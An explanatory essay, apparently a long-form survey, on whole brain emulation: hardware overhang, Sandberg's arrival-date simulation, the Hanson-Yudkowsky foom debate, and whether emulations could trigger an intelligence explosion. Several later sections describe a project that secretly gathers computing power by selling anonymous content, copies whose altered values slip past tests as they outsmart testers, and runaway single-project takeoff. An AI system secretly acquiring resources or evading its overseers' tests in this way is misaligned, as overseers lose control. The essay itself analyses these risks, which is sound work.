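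If scanning comes last, people would get more warning than that. The models would already work on animals, and outsiders could track how much tissue the microscopes scan each year. But there would already be enough computers to run many copies of the first human scans, so a few scanned people could become a great many workers. Hanson thought in 1994 that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job, because they would have more experience than latecomers and employers would already know what they could do. Whoever controlled those scans would be in a very strong position.

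### A thousand copies for the price of one

Suppose a computer that can run one emulation at human speed costs $1 billion in some year, and computing prices halve every two years. If the scan and the model are ready, the first emulation starts work that year. Under the assumptions of Hanson's growth model, it must earn about $400 million a year to cover interest and the computer's depreciation, which is more than almost anyone's labour is worth.

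If modelling takes another 20 years, prices halve ten times while everyone waits. The gain in copies per dollar is

2^(delay / halving time) = 2^(20/2) = 1,024

The same $1 billion now buys about 1,000 emulations at roughly $1 million each. Each must earn about $400,000 a year, as some surgeons and lawyers already do. After a delay of 40 years, $1 billion buys a million copies at about $1,000 each, and they could undercut almost any office worker. This spare capacity is usually called hardware overhang. An owner could also use it to run one emulation 1,000 times as fast, provided the work divides well among 1,000 times as many processors.

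The size of the overhang depends heavily on the halving time. If the halving time is 2.5 years, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimated, a 20-year delay multiplies copies per dollar by 256.

The calculation also assumes that the buyer is too small to affect the price of computers. If everybody wants emulations at once, their number is limited by the machines that already exist. Erdil and Besiroglu's ceiling of 100 million simulated workers is based on 10^15 calculations per second per worker. If each worker instead needs 10^19, Kurzweil's figure for a synapse-by-synapse simulation, the same machines could run only 10,000. Any further increase would have to wait for factories to make more chips, so a large overhang would make the start sudden but would not necessarily provide a large workforce.

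### Early and soft, or late and sharp

The best-known argument about overhang originally concerned designed AI. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined an argument they found in Moravec, Vinge and others. According to this argument, computers more powerful than a brain will be cheap within several decades, human-level software will probably follow within two more decades, and human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

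Critics usually attack the step from hardware to software. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the talk he and Carl Shulman gave on the paper, accepts much of their criticism. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically, probably because research has steps that must happen in order. Someone has to have an idea, build the experiment and wait for the result before anyone can take the next step, so 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot replace 1,000 people working for ten.

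Shulman and Sandberg then asked what each side of this dispute should expect. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as somebody can afford a computer that runs it. Little computing power will be left over for more copies, so at first the boom can grow only as fast as hardware does. If software is the obstacle, hardware will already be better than required when the first AI succeeds, so it can run as many copies, or as one very fast mind, almost immediately. Someone optimistic about software should therefore expect an early and fairly gentle singularity, while a pessimist should expect a late and sharp one. Sandberg added that it seemed hard to argue coherently for a singularity that was both late and smooth.

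The evidence about AI is now dated, because neural networks have improved a great deal as companies spent more computing power on training them. But the argument about what follows from a software delay doesn't depend on that evidence. Sandberg pointed out that it also applies to emulation, with neuroscience in place of software. Neuroscience may be an even better example of work that has to happen in order, because a faster chip does little to speed up an experiment on living cells.

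### Sandberg's 100,000 futures

Sandberg later built a simulation to estimate when emulation might arrive and how much overhang there would be. It is a Monte Carlo model, which means that it draws each uncertain quantity at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times. Each of his 100,000 runs went as follows:

1. Draw the level of detail that an emulation needs. The average is a detailed simulation of the electrical activity in neurons, which was the consensus at the 2007 workshop, and the spread is about one level on the roadmap's scale. This gives the computing power required.
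2. Draw a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Fit a curve to a random resampling of historical data on computing prices. The curve rises and then levels off. The hardware date is when the budget first buys enough power.
4. Draw a date within the next 30 years when serious, industrial-scale research begins. Scanning succeeds about ten years after that, give or take ten. The time needed for neuroscience is much more uncertain, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
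5. Take the latest of the three dates.

The model assumes that emulation is possible and that the scans contain the necessary information. Sandberg saw no way to put a probability on either. He also ran the model with older price data that Nordhaus had collected, and with computing prices that fall exponentially and never level off.

| Computing data | Median arrival | Middle half of dates | Hardware never good enough | Which technology comes last |
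|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data set, levelling off | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% of runs | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| Nordhaus's data, levelling off | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% of runs | Neuroscience 51%, hardware 32%, scanning 17% |
| Steady exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Does not occur | Usually hardware |

The dates are widely spread because Sandberg was unsure about the inputs, so the spread doesn't show how long the arrival itself would take. To estimate how abrupt it would be, he counted how many emulations $1 million would buy on the first day, since he thought emulations start to compete with people at around that price. When hardware comes last, the number is between a thousandth of an emulation and one, because the assumed budgets range from $1 million to $1 billion. When scanning or neuroscience comes last, the number can be enormous. The most tightly clustered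 half of all the scenarios stays below 1,000 copies, but the top quarter starts at several billion and the top tenth at 10^16.

Sandberg doubted that these extremes deserve much weight, and a physical limit in one of his footnotes is a good reason to reject some of them. The upper end of his 90 per cent range for computing power in 2100 is 3 × 10^52 instructions per second per dollar, but the limit is about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of matter. A dollar would therefore have to buy some 300 kilograms of computer running at the physical limit. The model's curves level off, but it doesn't require them to do so below that limit. The model also ignores the cost of electricity, although some of its early emulations use more than the whole world generated in 2010.

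The steady exponential produces the kind of future that Sandberg had found hard to argue for in 2010, in which emulation arrives late, in about 2115, and the overhang is generally mild. A late arrival is abrupt if the hardware was ready before the neuroscience, but it can be smooth if hardware was the last requirement to be met. Even in the main run, emulation tends to arrive later in the cases where hardware comes last.

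Several inputs are now out of date. The main data set on computing prices comes from a 2006 paper, and Sandberg himself wanted newer figures. Twelve of the 30 years in which research might start have also passed, so if no project of that size has begun, the average starting date moves from 2029 to 2035.

The $1 billion budget ceiling looks far too low, now that the largest AI data centres cost many times as much. If prices halve every two years, a $100 billion budget would bring the hardware date forward by about 13 years. It would also make the arrival more gradual, because the price of an emulation would take 33 years to fall from $100 billion to $1 million, compared with 20 years from $1 billion. After rich sponsors got the first emulation, everyone else would therefore have longer to prepare for cheap ones.

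### The race Hanson imagined

Sandberg's model stops when the first emulation works. Hanson had described what might happen next in a November 2008 blog post, "Emulations Go Foom" ("foom" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely fast). The post and its replies appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

In Hanson's scenario, the right to make emulations for less than most people's wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. A project with a 1 per cent chance of success might therefore be good value for society even at a trillion dollars, but Hanson doubted that anyone able to direct that much money would believe in it. Once such a project cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within a decade, because few investors tolerate losses for longer, and the remaining groups would learn from those failures what to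 avoid.

Each group would first aim for as much accuracy as it could afford, to get a working emulation that people could talk to. Eventually one group would make an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative. Even if that emulation were very expensive, news of it would draw huge investment to rival groups. Hanson could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought the leader would be little more than a year ahead.

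Engineers would next try to cut the cost of running an emulation, testing one shortcut after another and checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. Hanson expected them to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude fairly easily, and then to find further savings much harder. A firm would start selling emulations once they cost well below the wages in some profession, allowing for their speed, and once it could find members of that profession to scan. It might need months or years to get regulatory approval and persuade customers to reorganise their work. By then the leader might have changed, since the first group to build an emulation need not be the first to make a cheap one.

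Hanson concluded that the winner would become fantastically rich but would not take over the world. At most, a leading country might dominate as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

Shulman thought this far too relaxed. He pointed out that Google and the hedge fund Renaissance keep technical secrets for months, and that armies keep them for longer. A government that understood what emulations could do would seize the firm. It could then scan a few loyal experts and run millions of copies who all began with the same aims. Hanson replied that identical twins fight and ideological movements split, so a million copies of one person would not stay united for long. He also denied that owning the cheapest emulations gives a firm any special advantage, because every emulation it keeps for its own research is one it could have rented out. James Miller, an economist who took part in the debate,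 added that a rival with good prospects could raise all the money it needed. Shulman agreed only on condition that lenders could count on the law to get their money back. (He also thought the leader would pull ahead by using emulated engineers to improve emulations, which is a separate argument.)

Hanson's confidence is hard to reconcile with his own growth forecast. If the economy doubles every 18 months, as in his growth model, a year's lead is less than one doubling. If it doubles every month, a firm that grew at that rate for a year while its rivals stood still would be about 4,000 times its original size. His answer depends on leaks and on customers being slow to accept emulations at first. It is strongest if the first emulation is expensive. With a large overhang, the leader could put thousands of copies to work on the first day, and a year's lead might be enough.

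One way to shrink the lead is to publish the research. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that open methods and free software would make the technology safer if people can keep the computers that run emulations secure, but may make it more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. They tentatively favour openness. The risk of theft would also grow with the overhang, because a thief can run millions of copies only if computing is cheap. Hanson warned in 1994 that an upload who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of enslaved copies.

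### Does delay help?

Hanson argued in 1994 that slowing the research to avoid a sudden change would make the change more sudden. Computers would keep improving while politics delayed uploading, so uploads would be cheaper to copy and to run fast once they arrived. In the earlier example, every two years of delay doubles the number of copies per dollar. A more sudden transition would bring more risk of military and social instability. It would also be more unequal, because the first few uploads could fill more of the jobs before anyone else was scanned.

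This is true only if hardware is already good enough. If the models would be ready in five years and the computers in fifteen, a ban that delays the models by ten years creates no overhang. The argument also assumes that the ban leaves the computer industry alone. In 2010, Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law as one possible precaution, but then asked who would want to.

Hanson wrote in a footnote to his essay that delaying advanced nanotechnology would make its arrival less sudden, because ordinary manufacturing would improve in the meantime and nanotechnology would be a smaller advance over it. Emulation could also arrive less abruptly if it were delayed and other machines became able to do more human work in the meantime. Hanson assumed they would not, since his essay is about a world in which designed AI is very hard.

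Delay gives people time to prepare, but *Why early singularities are softer* argues that few will pay to maintain defences against a technology that has disappointed everyone for decades. Sandberg suggested working harder on scanning and on the neuroscience that emulation needs, so that hardware would arrive last. He admitted the risk that the neuroscience would get stuck anyway.

### Slow, costly and slightly mad

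Miller gave the clearest picture in the debate of a gradual arrival. He imagined a group with $300 million that rents spare computing power instead of buying a machine. Because it needs only about a thousand hours to show that emulation works, it could use roughly $3 billion worth of hardware. The emulation might run at a tenth of human speed, so it would live through about four days in that time. It would have no commercial value, but everyone would know that computers were getting cheaper and could work out that commercially useful emulations were coming.

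If the hardware to emulate a mind at a tenth of human speed costs $3 billion, emulating one at full speed would cost $30 billion. If prices halve every two years, that cost would take about 30 years to fall to $1 million. Society would have a generation's warning, so the arrival of emulations would not be sudden.

Hanson's cost-cutting stage is the main reason this timetable might be too long. A thousandfold saving from better software would remove 20 of the 30 years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who debated Hanson in 2008, doubted that anyone could save so much without understanding how the emulation thinks, and thought that people who did understand it could also upgrade it. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than necessary. This is plausible, because cautious builders would include anything that might matter, and Kurzweil's two estimates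 for simulating a brain differ by a factor of a thousand. But Kurzweil's lower estimate depends on knowing what each brain region computes, which is closer to Yudkowsky's point. If Hanson is right, the 30 years might shrink to ten or fifteen, which is still a long warning.

Miller thought governments would put trillions of dollars into the race once they saw that cheap emulations were possible, and that the United States and China might each take great risks to win. That much money would bring costs down faster and shorten the warning time.

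Early emulations may also be defective, but it is less clear whether defects would make their arrival gradual. A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, argued that emulation could be an unusually abrupt advance because it amounts to stealing a technology rather than designing it. If an advanced civilisation had left its machines in a locked room, slightly better lock-picking tools would bring no benefit until they opened the door. Hanson's warning that nearly correct emulations would go mad also suggests an abrupt arrival, since nobody would want to employ a mad emulation.

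Another participant replied that there is a continuum between copying a brain in detail and learning useful principles from it. The post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial emulations must come before a whole one. These would warn anyone paying attention, but they might not do much for the economy. A working copy of the visual cortex would have to compete with ordinary image software, and it couldn't do a lawyer's job.

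A defective emulation of a whole brain might be more useful than an emulation of part of one. An emulation that stayed sane for only a week could still do a week's work, after which its owner could delete it and start again from a saved copy. It would not remember its colleagues or learn from its mistakes from one run to the next, so it would suit short, self-contained jobs such as checking a contract. As the models improved and emulations stayed sane for months and then years, they could take on longer projects. Employers would then adopt emulations for one kind of job at a time, even if hardware had been cheap enough for decades.

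## Could emulations start an intelligence explosion?

In Hanson's growth model, the economy speeds up because it gains more workers of ordinary human ability. An intelligence explosion would go further, through a feedback loop in which minds design better minds, which design better ones still. If emulations could start one, change might come much faster than the model's 18-month doubling time and might begin inside a single laboratory.

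### Good's machine and Chalmers's premises

Vinge and others credit the idea of an intelligence explosion to I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good therefore called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

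An earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), had set a lower threshold, with the explosion starting as soon as a machine is good enough to work on designing a better one. An emulated engineer might meet that condition, but she would not be ultraintelligent, because she would surpass her original only in speed. Good thought designers would need to understand more about the brain, human thought, or both, and he did not have copying brains in mind.

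The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument from three premises:

1. Equivalence: before long, there will be artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Extension: soon after that, there will be artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Amplification: soon after that, there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

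Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so all three premises could be true without a sudden take-off. He also makes each premise conditional on no disaster, ban or reluctance preventing people or machines from using their abilities.

Chalmers uses emulation to support the first premise. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the result would be artificial intelligence. He measures intelligence only by behaviour, which avoids disputes about whether an emulation would really understand anything. The most important remaining objection is that something nonphysical, which no machine could reproduce, helps to control the brain. He sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter closed. His second argument for the premise is that evolution produced human intelligence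 without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should manage it faster. The premise could therefore be true even if nobody ever emulates a brain.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, on some reasonable scale, and superintelligence requires 100 times human intelligence, then 49 generations are enough. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the process levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are the most serious obstacle built into the process itself. He replies that small differences in ability can have large effects on what people design, citing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, whereas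 an average person would have designed nothing important.

### Better copies of the same person

Emulation causes trouble for the second premise. Chalmers supports this premise by arguing that people will produce artificial intelligence by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. People could improve almost every program ever written and most learning algorithms. Biological reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible because, as Chalmers points out, getting better at sex does not produce more intelligent children.

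Emulation has the same limitation. A better scan may make a confused emulation sane, but once the emulation behaves like the original person, further accuracy only increases the resemblance. Chalmers concludes that going beyond the human level will require another method as well. He still accepts the second premise, because he expects emulation to help people find an extendible method. Emulated researchers could work on fast hardware or in large groups, engineers could modify them, and studying them could teach neuroscientists how thinking works.

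Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that needs no general measure of intelligence, and it suits emulation better. It needs only a self-amplifying ability, such as his example of programming, where a system with more of the ability can create systems with proportionately more again. For a laboratory full of emulations, the ability could be the amount of research it does per dollar of hardware. This could rise without any individual emulation becoming more intelligent, provided the research goes into making emulations faster or cheaper.

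### Thinking 1,000 times faster

Speed is the simplest thing to improve. Faster emulations could design faster chips, which would speed up the emulations further. The artificial intelligence researcher Ray Solomonoff described this loop in 1985, and Yudkowsky summarised it in 1996. If computing speed doubles after every two subjective years of the designers' work, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

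Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since he does not count extra speed as extra intelligence. The result would be what Vinge called weak superhumanity. The laws of physics would eventually stop the explosion, but the physical parts of the work would slow it much earlier.

Let w be the share of research time that people spend waiting for physical experiments, and v the factor by which the researchers' thinking speeds up. Research as a whole then speeds up by

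1 / (w + (1 − w)/v)

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it for programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. If researchers spend a tenth of their time waiting, thinking 1,000 times faster makes research only about 9.9 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking would make it only ten times faster. If they spend half their time waiting, research can at most double in speed. If they spend only 1 per cent of it waiting, thinking 1,000 times faster makes research about 91 times faster.

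The limit also means that speeds in Yudkowsky's series never become infinite. Suppose that a tenth of each two-year cycle goes on making and testing the chips. That work takes about ten weeks however fast the designers think, so speed would eventually double about every ten weeks. Chips would still become 1,000 times faster in five to six years. But new chip factories take years to build, and if half of each two-year cycle were physical work, speed would double about once a year in the long run.

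Sped-up researchers could reduce the waiting by running many experiments at once and taking the time to choose the most informative ones. If they needed half as many experiments, the 9.9-fold gain would become almost 20-fold. Experiments on emulated brains would also run on computers, so they would speed up along with the researchers. Waiting for experiments would therefore severely limit work on chips or living cells, but would slow work on the emulation software much less.

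### A project staffed by its own engineers

*Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (Shulman, 2008), written during the debate with Hanson, bases its case for a fast take-off on the emulation software. It starts from the point where running an emulated engineer costs less than hiring a human one. The project would then do best to scan its own staff. It could run the copies at high speed while they studied whatever they did not know, then duplicate the ones who had finished. Expert labour would no longer be scarce, and the project's progress would depend on how much hardware it had.

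He describes the loop with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving the emulation design. The hardware base, h, is the computing power available to the project. Efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it rises as knowledge does. So

ds/dt = h × e(s)

More knowledge lets each emulation run on less hardware, so the same hardware can hold more researchers, who produce knowledge faster. Shulman does not specify how e depends on s, but the simplest choice is to make e proportional to s^p. The loop then follows the equation for hyperbolic growth, with p in place of r, so knowledge grows faster than exponentially if p is above 1 and slower than exponentially if p is below 1.

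Suppose 5,000 people spent ten years getting to this point, which is 50,000 researcher-years. The project then gets enough hardware to run a million emulated researchers at human speed. The table shows how long they would need to make emulations 10, 100 and 1,000 times cheaper to run.

| When total research doubles, efficiency rises | 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
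| 1.4 times (p = 0.5) | 11 months | 10 years | 100 years |
| 2 times (p = 1) | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 2.8 times (p = 1.5) | 20 days | 29 days | 33 days |

The first row describes a useful improvement programme, and the other two describe explosions. Nobody knows which row is right, and p may change as research continues.

Shulman thought the amount of hardware would determine whether emulations started an intelligence explosion. With too little, he wrote, self-improvement would become very slow, while ten times more than steady growth requires would cause an immediate explosion. In this simple version, extra hardware shortens every time in the table by the same proportion but does not move the project to a different row. The amount still matters a great deal, because at Kurzweil's higher estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a brain, all the world's computers could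 run only about 10,000 emulations, and the first tenfold saving in the middle row would then take more than 11 years.

Shulman expected an emulation project to find the hardware it needed. A government could assign the project a large part of the nation's server farms. A private firm could have its emulations create music, games and books, sell these online without revealing who made them, and spend the proceeds on computing power. It might also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who had server time to offer.

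### When the easy savings run out

Hanson thought cost savings would come easily at first and then get much harder, with most coming from many small improvements and only a few from key insights. If he was right, the loop would weaken, and p in the table might start above 1 and then fall well below it.

Shulman replies that when emulations became cheaper than human engineers, several thousand humans, many of them less able than the best engineers, would still be making substantial progress. A workforce hundreds of times larger, made up of copies of the best, should then get much further, even with diminishing returns. This is a fair point, but it depends on how many easy cost savings remain when emulations become cheaper than engineers. If computers are expensive, human engineers must find most of these savings just to bring an emulation's cost below their own wages, which leaves the hard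 ones for the emulations. With a large hardware overhang, the first emulation may already be cheaper than an engineer, and all the easy savings are still available.

Even if the loop stopped after those easy efficiency gains, the effect could be dramatic. If the project cut the computing power each emulation needed by a factor of 1,000, the hardware that ran a million researchers would run a billion, though they would not be any more intelligent. Yudkowsky, who sided with Shulman in most of the debate, said that emulations that merely ran as people in silicon would be "just more of the same but faster" and not an intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

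Hanson also said that Shulman's argument "represents a basic economic confusion". He argued that selling emulations for more than they cost makes a firm rich, but that wealth does not make it better at finding the next improvement. Yudkowsky replied that the leading firm would get its researchers wholesale while everyone else paid retail. Hanson answered that ordinary firms should then gain by joining large cooperatives and selling to each other at cost, but real conglomerates usually do better when broken up. Shulman responded that the first firm to know how to build cheap emulations would get far more research for its money than rivals that still had to hire people (Hanson and Yudkowsky).

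Hanson's economics is mainly relevant to who would win. If the leader rents out its emulations, its rivals' research speeds up too, and the feedback operates across the whole industry. Hanson expected firms to use fast emulations to improve emulation software and computer chips. He thought the economy would then settle into a faster growth rate, because easy gains always come first.

### Workers who accept deletion

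A million researchers would be hard to manage. Human organisations lose much of their effort to rivalry, distrust and self-interest, but Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that emulations could avoid much of this. He uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, much as worker bees do for the hive.

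One benefit is better use of hardware. People work best when they are rested and interested. An owner could save an emulation in that state, start a copy whenever a short job came in, and delete the copy when the job was done. The hardware would then never run an emulation who was asleep or working slowly. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. For longer jobs, the owner could save a new version of the emulation after she had learned what the job required, and start copies from that. An emulation who feared deletion would try to avoid this treatment, but a member of a superorganism would accept it.

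The other benefit is trust, because every fresh copy of a saved emulation starts with the same loyalties. Managers could put copies through psychological tests and staged temptations, and monitor the software as they responded. They could then use as many copies as they liked, deleting each before experience could change its aims. Such a group could cooperate without contracts, police or courts. It could also keep its wages up by limiting how many copies it made of itself, whereas separate owners would need a law against piracy to do the same.

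Shulman suggests how rival superorganisms could enforce treaties. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which could send only short public messages. After every inspection, the teams would revert to an earlier saved state so they could not take military secrets home.

A project needs only a few suitable people who would agree to such a life, because it can copy them. Some philosophers, following Derek Parfit, hold that what matters in survival is psychological continuity. On some versions of this view, deleting a copy made this morning is no worse than forgetting a day. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Other people might dislike deletion but accept it for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

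Competition would favour lineages of emulations whose members are willing to be deleted. When wages barely cover the rent on hardware, a lineage that produces slightly more can outbid the others for computers. Such superorganisms might also have an advantage in war. If a first strike would destroy the enemy but kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population, ordinary people would consider it a disaster, whereas a superorganism could replace its losses on captured hardware and regard them as routine deletions.

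The argument is strongest for short, repetitive work, such as inspection or guard duty. It is weaker for research, whose value builds up over months and years. If managers reset a researcher every evening, she loses what she learned that day. If they keep the updated version instead, they also keep any change in her loyalties, and Hanson's objection that twins fight and movements split applies again. A large group of copies may also share the same blind spots. Superorganisms could still waste less effort than human organisations, which would speed up Shulman's feedback loop, but better coordination would not by itself change p.

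### Selecting among altered copies

Unlike these methods, selection might produce a mind better than the best person available to scan. Shulman suggests teaching thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, testing them all, and using the most successful as the starting point for the next round. Engineers could do the same with changes to the emulation itself, imitating the effects of drugs, brain surgery or different genes. Most of the altered copies would be impaired or mentally ill. The engineers would delete these and keep the few that had improved.

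This loop could exceed human intelligence without anyone understanding why a change worked. The best copy from each round becomes the template for the next, and a sufficiently improved template can also think of better changes to try. Since the selected copies would be better researchers, this is the closest emulation alone comes to the loop Good described.

Testing would limit the speed of an intelligence explosion. An emulated researcher may need to work for a subjective year before anyone can tell whether an alteration has made her better at research or only better at tests. At 1,000 times human speed, that year takes under nine hours, but running 10,000 copies that fast takes as much hardware as running ten million at human speed. A project with a thousandth of that hardware could test only ten copies at a time at the higher speed, or all 10,000 at human speed, with each round taking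 a year.

Each additional copy tested also tends to add less. If the effects of the alterations follow a bell curve, the best of 100 copies is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9. The average altered copy will be worse than the original, because most changes do harm.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could improve emulated brains much. He listed "difficulty of modifying the brainware without superhuman intelligence" among the disadvantages that emulations would share with other modified humans. Programmers write code so that one part can be changed without breaking the rest, but brains did not evolve to be easy to edit. Every small change to a brain might make it worse, even if a very different design would be far better.

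Chalmers, discussing this problem in general terms, thinks a dead end is unlikely because minds can vary in so many ways, which leaves many possible paths to improvement. Designers can also jump to a promising design that is quite different from the current one, which natural selection cannot do. The first point helps the case for emulation, but the second helps little at the start, because jumping requires understanding that a project based on copying may lack. Emulations would be far easier to study than living brains, however, since researchers could record every simulated cell, undo any change and rerun the same day. If Yudkowsky was right that people able to make Hanson's cost savings could also upgrade emulations, editing would become practical at about the same time as those savings.

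### Would the winners still want the same things?

An alteration that makes an emulated person work harder may do so by making her care less about other people. Researchers who select only for results would keep the alteration, perhaps without noticing that she cares less. Selection begins before the first alteration, because only people who can tolerate the idea of having thousands of damaged copies made of themselves would volunteer.

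Chalmers thinks emulations would probably keep the basic values of the people they came from, and so may be less risky than machines designed from scratch. He adds that the differences would grow if engineers later adjusted an emulation's values. Shulman suggests testing altered copies carefully, having earlier versions do some of the testing, and returning regularly to saved states. Returning to a saved state protects well against gradual drift but discards any improvement made since. Developers who want to keep an improvement have to trust their tests, which become less reliable as the copies become cleverer than the testers. Developers could leave long gaps between rounds of changes to give each slightly improved generation time to learn how to make the next change safely.

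Shulman expects intense competition to make rival groups adopt alterations that raise output even if these also raise the risk of insanity or changed values, because groups that refused would fall behind and be unable to pay for hardware. He thinks this danger would give superorganisms a strong reason to form a single authority that could stop the race, but that they might acquire quite inhuman values first.

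A change of values would make an explosion more dangerous, but could prevent one only by persuading people to hold back, which is one of the defeaters Chalmers allows for. He considers lack of motivation, including active prevention, the most likely reason for an intelligence explosion not to happen. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

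### Emulations that build something else

Emulated researchers could avoid the difficulty of editing a brain by writing a new mind instead. During the debate, Shulman asked Hanson to imagine spending 100 years studying the relevant work in eight hours, then splitting into a million copies who each thought 1,000 times faster than a human. He asked whether these copies would really fail to build a superhuman AI within a month. They would also have working emulations to experiment on, so they could learn how human minds solve problems and use the same methods in their designs.

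This example assumes extreme speeds, since a century in eight hours is more than 100,000 times human speed. Hanson replied to the group that his scenario assumed emulation without other forms of machine intelligence, which leaves the question open. He had already said that his experience in AI research led him to expect the later innovations in expanding and reorganising minds to be very hard, although an enormously wealthy emulation society might well manage them.

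Emulations designing an AI would also have to wait for it to train. Training might take a month on a large computer, and the designers could not shorten that by thinking faster. At 1,000 times human speed, they would experience the month as about 83 years. They could pause themselves until it was over, but the project would still be delayed by a month. Training would also use computers that could otherwise run emulations, so more training would mean fewer researchers.

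Emulations could start an intelligence explosion by designing AI, without improving themselves. This answers Chalmers's doubt about the second premise, because designed AI is likely to be extendible even though emulation is not. Once the emulations had built an AI better than they were at designing the next one, AI systems would take over the work of improving AI. Human values would then be less secure, because the new AI would not be a copy of anyone and its builders would have to give it values deliberately.

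## How does emulation differ from other accounts of take-off?

An emulation economy could take off even if it contained no mind smarter than the volunteers who were scanned. Most other accounts of take-off depend on either smarter minds or an acceleration that began long ago. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky sorted these accounts into three schools because he objected to people conflating them.

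### Three schools and a misfit

The school that Yudkowsky calls Accelerating Change, in which he includes Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change people will live through. Its stronger form adds that progress follows smooth curves, which would let forecasters predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive.

The Event Horizon school expects technology to improve on human intelligence and so produce a future stranger than most science fiction. The stronger form of the view is that nobody can predict anything about that future, just as you couldn't know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move unless you played as well as it does. Yudkowsky names only Vinge as an advocate.

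He places himself and Good in the Intelligence Explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its stronger claim is that each improvement will trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process creates superintelligence.

Yudkowsky mainly argues that the core claims support each other while the strong claims conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law to 2099, long after machines have overtaken people, is predicting a future that would be unpredictable under the strong Event Horizon view. That person also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after much faster minds take over, which contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion view.

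Individual writers fit these schools only roughly. Vinge's 1993 essay includes Good's loop, and by 1998 he firmly defended only a mild version of the Event Horizon claim. Kurzweil expects superhuman minds too, but he uses them to explain why his curve will continue.

Yudkowsky's list doesn't include Hanson, and growth driven by emulation doesn't fully fit any of the schools. It feeds on itself, as Accelerating Change says, but it starts with a sudden break from the earlier growth trend. It would be fairly predictable at first, because the new workers would have human motives. Its feedback loop multiplies workers without making them more intelligent.

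### Could one project outrun the world?

In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky both took very fast change seriously, but they disagreed about where it would happen. Yudkowsky thought a single project might improve its AI until it was more powerful than everyone else combined. Hanson expected firms to copy each other and trade, which would spread faster growth through the whole economy.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool (Hanson and Yudkowsky). It owns a set of tools useful for improving one another, and it keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but by his count no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate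 of the world economy.

The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was years ahead on the most powerful invention of the century, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

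According to Hanson, a leader can pull further ahead when success depends on a few crucial design choices and when past wins make the next win easier. Leads are smaller when competitors can learn each other's methods, share technical standards or depend on each other for supplies. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, whereas farming and industry spread much more evenly. He thought this was mainly because information had become harder to keep secret.

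Yudkowsky added a condition he called recursivity, which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Better software helped the team work but didn't change their brains. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and saw no reason why AI should gain more from past wins than a human team with good tools would.

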